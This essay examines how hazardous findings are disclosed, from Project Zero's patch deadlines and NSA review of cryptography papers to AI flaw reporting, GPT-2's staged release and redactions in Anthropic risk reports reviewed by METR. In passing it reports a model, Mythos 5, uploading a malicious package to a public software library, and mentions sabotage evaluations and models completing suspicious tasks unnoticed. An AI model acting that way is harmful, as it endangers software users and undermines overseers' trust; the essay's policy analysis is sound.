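For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to release details of security flaws. Many patches took over six months and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). A vendor had no reason to hurry if it believed only the researcher knew of the flaw. But attackers were regularly finding or buying the same flaws, so the researchers started setting disclosure deadlines.

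By July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors patched 85% within the 90 days and most of the rest within the 14-day extension.

These figures show that vendors usually meet the deadline, but not how slow they would have been without one. Google also reports that one vendor's response time for the same product improved by 40% over seven years, and that another vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google has a stake in its own policy, though, and much else about software development changed in those years. The team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for problems other researchers reported. Even so, the improvement over the earlier decade is large enough that deadlines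 probably helped.

A patch that arrives on time may still not work. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, normally gave vendors 120 days before disclosing a flaw. In 2022 it cut this to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that got around an earlier patch, because it kept having to buy such flaws, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022).

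Google argued that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helped attackers. Most attacks need several flaws in combination, and Project Zero typically published only one. Anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could usually have built a similar attack without Google's help, so almost nobody was in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", able to use the published flaw but unable to manage without it. The argument was plausible when supplying the rest took rare skills, but AI tools have made that work much easier.

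### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero announced a new policy on 13 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. The period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. In the earlier examples, the patches came on days 47 and 83, each 30 days before the details. Under the 30-day rule, the details would come out 17 and 53 days before the patches.

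Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons for the policy. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the wait. It also lets attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month protects nobody. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves little time to negotiate with vendors.

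The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases that support this. Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn the patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in half an hour. In the third case, a researcher agreed with the distributors of the Linux operating system to keep a flaw secret for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch.

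Anthropic changed its policy three days after Google. It will cut the deadline for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's software from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on 1 January 2027. Project Zero has just abandoned its 30-day pause between the patch and the full technical details, but Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps one. OpenAI had responded to the growing number of flaws with *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), which set no default deadline because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix.

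Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users to unpatched flaws, and could lead vendors to fix the flaws Google reported before more serious ones or to give up on the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Maintainers are already far behind. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%.

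### Announcing a flaw without describing it

People in computer security already register some results without their details. A public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each listed flaw its own number. Researchers and vendors can have a number reserved in advance, and the public sees only that the number is taken until somebody publishes the entry. Reserving a number prevents later confusion about which flaw people mean, but the number reveals less than a title would, so it does little for the finder's reputation.

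In July 2025, Project Zero began publishing the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The entries omit the researcher's name and the type of flaw, so they are less informative than the headings Anthropic published with its hashes.

Project Zero's trial of public notices was meant to speed up repairs, not to give credit. Announcing the trial, Willis (2025) wrote that a chip maker may fix its own code long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. A phone maker that sees a public notice can ask the chip maker about the coming fix. Willis called the notices "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and did not expect them to help attackers, because complex software is already known to have flaws.

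That is less true of small projects. In a Hacker News thread, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a commenter pointed out that over 90 days a stable open-source project may make fewer than ten changes that could concern security. Anyone who has seen the notice can watch for the change that fixes the flaw, then race to attack users who have not installed it. A register of AI results could have a similar problem if researchers who had registered a result later published harmless follow-up work that pointed to the sealed paper.

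Volunteers complained instead about being left to fix the flaws. Google's AI tool Big Sleep, whose reports were also part of the trial, found a flaw in FFmpeg, free video software that volunteers largely maintain, in code for playing the first few frames of a 1995 computer game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the maintainers asked why such a rich company reported flaws without supplying fixes. Many open-source developers felt that the early notices put more pressure on people who lacked the resources to respond, according to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*. Anthropic partly addresses this in its policy, where it promises to include suggested patches when it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project.

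The results so far do not show that the notices speed up patches. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists 38 flaws, reported between June and December 2025, that vendors had patched or left unpatched past the deadline. Vendors patched 25 of them within 90 days. Project Zero's 2026 list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes 46 flaws whose deadline had passed by 3 November, and vendors patched 37 of those in time. Across both lists, vendors patched 74% of these flaws in time, compared with 85% in the decade before the trial. The numbers are small and the mix of products has changed, so the notices may not have caused the drop.

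Only 15 of those 46 flaws had a patch within 30 days, the deadline that will apply from 2028. Google misses its own deadlines too. Five of the six overdue flaws on the 2026 list were in its Pixel and Android products.

Willis's main aim was to get patches to users sooner, and there is even less evidence on whether that happened. The 2026 list has a column for the date when the first user's device was known to be protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 patched flaws.

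The list's entries can also reveal more together than they do separately. Of the 44 flaws still within their deadline on 3 November, 30 were in Apple's software for handling images. No single entry would surprise an attacker, but 30 suggest that somebody has found a productive way to search that software for flaws. A title-only register could reveal information in the same way.

### When cryptographers let the NSA read first

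Earlier US government efforts to restrict cryptography came closer than delayed disclosure to reviewing research for hazards before publication. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, wrote to a professional society for engineers, warning that papers on cryptography at its next symposium might violate arms export law. The society went ahead, and the government did nothing. Around the same time, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on two inventions, an encryption device and a voice scrambler, and lifted both in 1978 after protests.

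*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel, considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed and partly because they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

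Under their plan, authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest changes, cuts or a delay, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and publishers were free to skip the procedure or ignore its outcome.

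The reviews began in 1981. An early press report, reposted as *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (1994), counted about 25 reviewed papers and no problems. By the time Wallerstein wrote, about 46 papers had been reviewed. The NSA had seen a risk in two of them, and it had settled both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a substantial share must have been reviewed.

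George Davida, the inventor of the encryption device, was the only member who opposed the plan. He thought basic research was hard to separate from knowledge about real systems, and that a voluntary review could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried that the plan was too weak. It feared a "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and it disliked having journal reviewers read papers while it was still checking them.

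A case in 1989 justified the second worry. The NSA objected to a paper from Xerox, and the company delayed publishing it, though Xerox denied that the agency had influenced its decision. According to the press report *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, one of the paper's reviewers, who disliked the restriction, gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who circulated it. An infohazard journal would run the same risk, because even an expert reviewer with a spotless record can leak a paper if they believe the public should have it.

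The same report quotes an NSA spokeswoman saying that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received, so the review was still operating eight years after it began. The review suited a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, and an agency that understood their work. It later became less important, probably more because cryptography grew into a large commercial field with researchers in many countries than because of any single dispute. Machine learning already has far more researchers than cryptography had then, and it has no agency whose technical judgement they all accept.

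In December 1980 the US National Science Foundation tried a firmer rule. It gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he report any result that might need to be classified and hold it back for up to 60 days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) objected when its researcher Ronald Rivest was due to receive a similar grant, and negotiated different wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, but at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

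### Reporting flaws in AI models

AI researchers have borrowed computer security's custom of telling the affected company before publishing. In 2023, for example, a group found that it could make ChatGPT repeat passages from its training data. The group told OpenAI and published about 90 days later. Only one company had to be told in that case, but some methods of getting around a model's safeguards work on many companies' models.

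*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. The survey found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so anyone who wanted every affected company to know had to fill in a form for each. Many AI researchers did not know where to report, and some posted their methods on social media instead.

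Reporting channels also change. In May 2026 Anthropic closed its separate programme for vulnerability reports and sent researchers to the one that pays rewards.

Longpre and colleagues built on proposals from 2025 to design a shared form for reporting flaws. The researcher first answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The researcher then sees only the questions relevant to the case, of which as few as six are required. The researcher can download the finished report or send it at once to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The system does not store reports centrally, which avoids creating another archive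 that someone might want to steal.

Sending one report to many companies saves time but increases the risk of a leak. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. That caution makes sense for a flaw in one vendor's code. But when ten companies each have to repair their own model, somebody has to tell them all, and a shared form at least ensures that they get the same information.

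Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found, and Longpre and colleagues improved it in response. They have not yet shown that the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They consider AI flaw reporting "decades behind" software flaw reporting.

### Which AI results can follow the same rules?

Coordinated disclosure works when a person or company is responsible for the flaw, they can fix it, and the details become mostly safe to publish once the fix has spread. The table applies these conditions to some kinds of AI result.

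| Result | Who can fix it | When the details become mostly safe |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in software for running AI models | The people who maintain the software | When most users have installed the patch |
| A way around the safeguards of one company's online model | The company | When the company has changed the model or its filters, if variants of the method fail too |
| A way around the safeguards of many models | Each developer separately | When the slowest developer has finished; perhaps never for models that people have downloaded |
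| A better way to imitate voices | No single organisation | When people stop trusting voices on the telephone, which could take many years |
| A much cheaper way to train any model | Nobody, because nothing is broken | No foreseeable date |

One advantage of an online model over ordinary software is that its developer can change it for every user at once, without handing out a patch that attackers could study. Attackers can still test whether the old method works and try variations on it, but only on the developer's own servers, where the developer may notice them. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can release a safer version but cannot make anyone delete the old one.

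Delayed disclosure fits the cheaper training method worst, because a deadline works by putting pressure on a vendor and a training method has no vendor. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix a flaw, the team publishes the details, because it no longer treats the report as a security matter. A register that copied this rule would publish results soonest when nobody could fix them. It could still borrow the private report and the dated public notice from computer security, but with review dates instead of deadlines.

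Google and Anthropic's reason for shortening their deadlines also has different consequences for AI research. If other people will soon discover a training method, keeping it secret achieves less, just as with a software flaw. But publishing a flaw early lets users know what to switch off and gives the vendor a reason to fix it quickly, whereas publishing a training method early doesn't protect anyone from the more powerful systems it makes possible. The argument for publishing the method would have to rest on the ordinary benefits of open science or the possibility that safety researchers would put it to good use.

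Some general advances cause a specific problem that somebody can repair. If a new training method makes models much better at attacking software, its developers could use a model trained that way to look for flaws, report them privately, and wait for the most important patches before publishing the method. This would protect the software they had checked, but it would not reduce the hazard of speeding up AI development. The patches could also take a long time, because thousands of flaws are already waiting for repair.

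## What do AI companies, conferences and laws require now?

AI researchers have no shared timetable like Project Zero's for publishing hazardous results. What they may publish depends mostly on their employer and on the conference or journal they choose. A few AI organisations have written their own rules for withholding research. California and the European Union have more recently begun to regulate what the largest developers publish about the risks of their models.

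### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Given a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes, it produced a coherent nine-paragraph news article. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam.

*Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) describes how OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI first published a version with 117 million parameters (numbers set during training) and withheld the larger versions, the training code and key parts of the data. In May it published a version with 345 million parameters and said it would share two larger ones, the biggest with 1.5 billion, with selected partners working on countermeasures. Some observers approved, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention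 or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

Several developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it. Partly because of OpenAI's argument, the developers of Grover, a model that could write and detect fake news, withheld its largest version. Connor Leahy, a programmer who had rebuilt the full GPT-2 on his own, planned to publish it but decided not to, to help establish a norm of responsible release. The two Brown University students published their version, so a similar model became public despite Leahy's decision.

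OpenAI published the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. By that measure, OpenAI had withheld only a slight improvement in the last stage.

The lack of known misuse is harder to interpret. The danger may have been small from the start, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. But outsiders got to test the model before everybody had it, which they could not have done if they had known only the title of the result.

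### Secrecy by default at MIRI and Conjecture

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that worked on the safety of very advanced AI, stopped publishing its findings by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quotes MIRI's director, Nate Soares, as writing that most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. It worried that open publication might speed up others' work towards a superintelligent machine that nobody could control. Jack Clark of OpenAI thought the experiment would at least provide data on what happens when a research organisation stops publishing by default.

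By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the research they had kept private, and the institute later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy protected anything valuable, or whether open criticism would have exposed the problems sooner.

Leahy later co-founded Conjecture, a London company that published its internal infohazard policy in 2022. Conjecture applies the policy only to information that could speed up the development of AI, and excludes anything that would merely embarrass the company. The policy assigns each project one of three levels.

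| Level | Who may know | Who must agree before the project becomes more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody, but the company cannot take the information back |

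Short lists reduce the chance of a leak. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and they act independently, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Even at 99% each, it is only 74%. Conjecture therefore tells people only what they need to know. Its definition of a leak includes letting outsiders know that the company is interested in a published technique for faster training, since this could draw attention to the technique.

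At Conjecture, Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify a refusal. ECAISA, Navaie's code for safety research, instead puts the burden of proof on whoever wants secrecy. Conjecture's rule makes more sense for a company that expects to accidentally find ways to make AI more capable, but it will also keep a lot of harmless work secret.

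Conjecture's policy sets no date for reconsidering a secret, and a single cautious colleague can keep a project closed indefinitely. When Conjecture published the policy, it was still recruiting the outsiders who were supposed to approve releases.

Employees sign agreements that repeat the policy, and anyone who deliberately leaks loses their job immediately. Leahy decided whether a leak was intentional, unless he was the suspect, in which case the next person in line did. The policy offers nothing to a researcher whose best work stays secret. Conjecture hoped other organisations would adopt similar rules so that staff could talk more freely across organisations. Colleagues within such a group would at least know who had done what, but a future employer outside it would not.

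### Six recommendations from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit organisations, aimed at the whole field. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, published in 2021, makes two recommendations to each of three groups:

- Researchers should disclose more in their papers and make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work.
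- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify bad ones.
- Conferences and journals should ask reviewers to consider how well a paper deals with its consequences, and set up a separate process for judging papers by their risk.

Commending researchers would reduce the penalty for admitting a danger, at least within their own organisation. The separate process comes closest to what an infohazard journal would need, because a reviewer who checks whether a method works may know little about who could misuse it.

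It is hard to trace any particular rule to the Partnership's recommendations. Conferences now ask authors about the effects of their work, but NeurIPS started doing so a year before the Partnership published its advice. The Partnership presented the paper as a basis for discussion and had no power to enforce it.

### What conferences ask of authors

The large machine-learning conferences mostly ask authors to describe risks and seldom ask them to withhold anything. Papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 had to include a checklist or face rejection without review. The checklist covered harmful uses and safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Reviewers were not supposed to reject a paper just because its authors didn't release their code, unless the code was central to its contribution. But NeurIPS also expected authors to give other researchers some way to reproduce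 or verify the main results, which would have been hard to do if they withheld their method.

ICML has required a statement on broader impact since 2024. For papers with no unusual risks, its 2025 template offered a stock statement that there are many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". This saves time for authors whose papers are harmless, but it also lets authors conceal a risk by using the standard wording.

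ICLR, another leading conference, has long posted submissions publicly while reviewers are still reading them. To handle hazardous papers, a conference would need a confidential way to submit them, reviewers allowed to read the full versions, and an exception to its usual expectations about reproducibility. An editor at an infohazard journal could grant that exception more easily than a conference with thousands of papers to process in a few months.

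### What Anthropic left out of its misuse report

Companies have gone further than conferences in publishing documents with parts removed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who used its Claude models for hacking, surveillance, weapons work and other banned purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involved biological research that could support weapons development.

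In the biology section, Anthropic withheld the names of the research institutions, the countries where the activity took place, and most details of the organisms and techniques. It named the chikungunya virus in one case but otherwise identified viruses and toxins only in broad terms. Its stated reason was mainly to protect the users rather than to keep methods secret. They were working scientists whom Anthropic did not accuse of meaning harm, and naming them or their laboratories could have endangered them. In the section on conventional weapons, Anthropic named Yemen, China and Russia as the places where users were based.

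Leaving out the names was fair to scientists who may have been doing legitimate work. It also means outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic judged them correctly, and that the scientists cannot defend themselves publicly without identifying themselves. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic gave its findings to government authorities and other AI companies, who were better able to act on them.

The report also had commercial value. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn (WDBO, 2026), and reporting that it had caught and banned dangerous users could reassure investors as well as inform governments.

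### An outside reviewer who saw everything

Anthropic has sometimes let an outsider judge its redactions. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, read a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. Anthropic (2025) said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It asked METR to comment on the cuts, and METR (2025) found them justified on balance.

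A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covers the model Claude Opus 4.6 and explains how METR judged each redaction. METR looked at how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reason was accurate, whether the cut balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

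Anthropic made five redactions, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR considered the intellectual property label appropriate overall, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought the fifth label should have mentioned the company's operational security as well as public safety. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm.

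This is reassuring about the five passages but reveals little about what the report left out entirely, which readers can't spot as they can a redaction. METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic and learned several relevant facts from the answers. For example, an automated check for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them, and staff had looked at those tasks themselves. A test of the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had problems that probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR could publish these facts, but it did not assess whether Anthropic should have included such information in the report.

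METR's independence also had limits. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the company had trained its new model. Anthropic could also have vetoed the whole review, a power METR wants to remove from future agreements. But METR was free to tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so if the review had never appeared, people would have asked why.

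### The survey behind a reassuring claim

METR's next review shows why an outside reader may need the evidence as well as the redacted text. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

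METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) draws on the survey's questions, which the public had not seen. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1%. Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered that the model fell short.

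METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the months the model had been in public use without automating any important field. It also expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in this report, so a review limited to redacted passages would have missed the problem.

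The February report also has an appendix that Anthropic lists in the table of contents only as "Appendix redacted", so readers don't learn even its title, which a title-only register would give them.

### One incident, removed completely

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report leaves out an entire incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company had its model Mythos 5 check a draft for omissions and excessive redactions. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished in 24 minutes. Its review ranked the missing incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and recommended publishing a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic published this criticism and agreed it was fair, but still left the incident out.

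A company's own model can't replace an independent reviewer, although this one did produce a criticism that the company may not have wanted to publish. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers (according to Anthropic's policy updates). In August, The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested a review.

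Anthropic has also published embarrassing material. To let other researchers build on its analysis, it released the transcript of an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In the August report itself, the company disclosed that for 11 months it had not run its filters against biological weapons on the platforms where contractors rated its models. Anthropic therefore probably does not redact everything that makes it look bad. But only someone who has read about the removed incident could judge why Anthropic removed it.

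### Why outsiders cannot tell a hazard from a trade secret

Crootof used the term "pretext problem" for developers using safety as an excuse for self-interested secrecy. She answered that a developer can withhold a system and still explain what it can do and why it is being withheld. Others can then criticise the reason if it sounds absurd. This works best when the developer gives a specific reason, such as "criminals could use this to imitate voices", because critics have almost nothing to discuss if the reason is only "public safety".

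Even an honest company may have both commercial and security reasons to redact the same paragraph. A description of how it monitors its models would help a rival build similar monitoring and show an attacker how to avoid it. If the company removed the description, nobody outside could tell which reason was decisive. METR could compare the labels on Anthropic's redactions with the text, and most of those it examined in March were commercial. Anthropic had labelled them that way itself, knowing that METR would check.

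Missing context causes a similar problem even when nothing is redacted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, examined how three large developers tested their models for biological risks. Outsiders could interpret the results of standard question-and-answer tests, because the test makers usually publish sample questions. For the other tests, the companies had not given enough information to show what a score meant. Some of those tests may be dangerous to describe in full, but a company could also leave out the description to hide a weak test.

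Politicians have the same difficulty. A letter from US Rep. Casar's office lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents, including whether the three it had found in a review of 141,006 test runs were the only ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) praised the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose, but only on the assumption that it was not silently leaving out the worst.

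According to a report carried by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic's updated scaling policy requires the company to disclose any redactions in its public risk reports. The policy also allows the company to divide a review of the full text among several outside experts. Each would see only the parts they need, which limits leaks, but somebody would still have to check that the parts add up to a sound argument.

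### California's law and the European code

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

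The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies that sign it a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories write a safety framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They give these to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The table compares both with Anthropic's own practice.

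| Rule or practice | Permitted reasons for removing text | Who can see more than the public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep the removed text for five years |
| EU code of practice | Protecting safeguards that would work less well if people knew about them, or sensitive commercial information | The AI Office, except for anything that national security law forbids sharing |
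| Anthropic's sabotage reports | Risk of misuse, or commercial sensitivity that outweighs the benefit to the public | Its technical staff and METR |

Under SB 53, a developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. This is similar to Navaie's public log, but without named reviewers, a date for reconsideration or an appeal. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, and the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that called an embarrassing result a public safety hazard might therefore break the law, but someone would have to discover this first, and the public version would contain little evidence of it.

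The European arrangement is stronger here, because officials receive the complete documents and can compare them with the published summaries. But it also keeps more from the public, since a summary can omit a subject without any sign that something is missing. Requiring companies both to explain each cut, as California does, and to show a regulator the full text, as Europe does, would be better than either requirement alone.

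SB 53 and the code regulate what companies disclose about their models and how they manage risk, but not whether a scientist may publish a hazardous paper. A developer could probably comply with both and still publish a method that made powerful AI much cheaper to build. A university group or small start-up that found the same method would usually fall outside both.

### What an employee may disclose

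An employee who thinks their company is hiding a serious risk has less freedom to disclose it than the company does. The employer controls what employees publish, and confidentiality agreements often bind people even after they leave. Non-disparagement agreements forbid even criticism that reveals no secrets. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign such agreements or risk losing company shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from the terms.

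In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Common Dreams, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then gave similar warnings. People can give such warnings without revealing confidential details, but nobody else can check whether the warnings are justified without those details.

Companies offer their own channels for raising concerns. Anthropic has described three: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its scaling policy. Such channels can allow a company to deal with a problem quickly without spreading hazardous information. They are less useful to someone whose complaint is that senior managers already know about a problem and have decided to do nothing.

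SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing some employees for reporting to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and from using a contract to stop such reports. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

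The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. Building a dangerous AI model, or publishing a paper that helps others build one, may not violate any law.

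SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper, but EU law can. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who disclose a breach publicly if, for example, they reported it to the authorities, who failed to act in time, or they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger.

The Californian limit has some merit for hazardous results, because an employee's report to an official need not reveal anything to attackers, while a newspaper article could spread the hazard as it warned the public. But confidential reporting protects the public only if the officials understand what they receive and have the power to respond. The employee could publish a hash of the report to prove later that they had given the warning, and when. Keeping a copy of the report at home might breach a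 confidentiality agreement, so they would need a lawyer's advice first.
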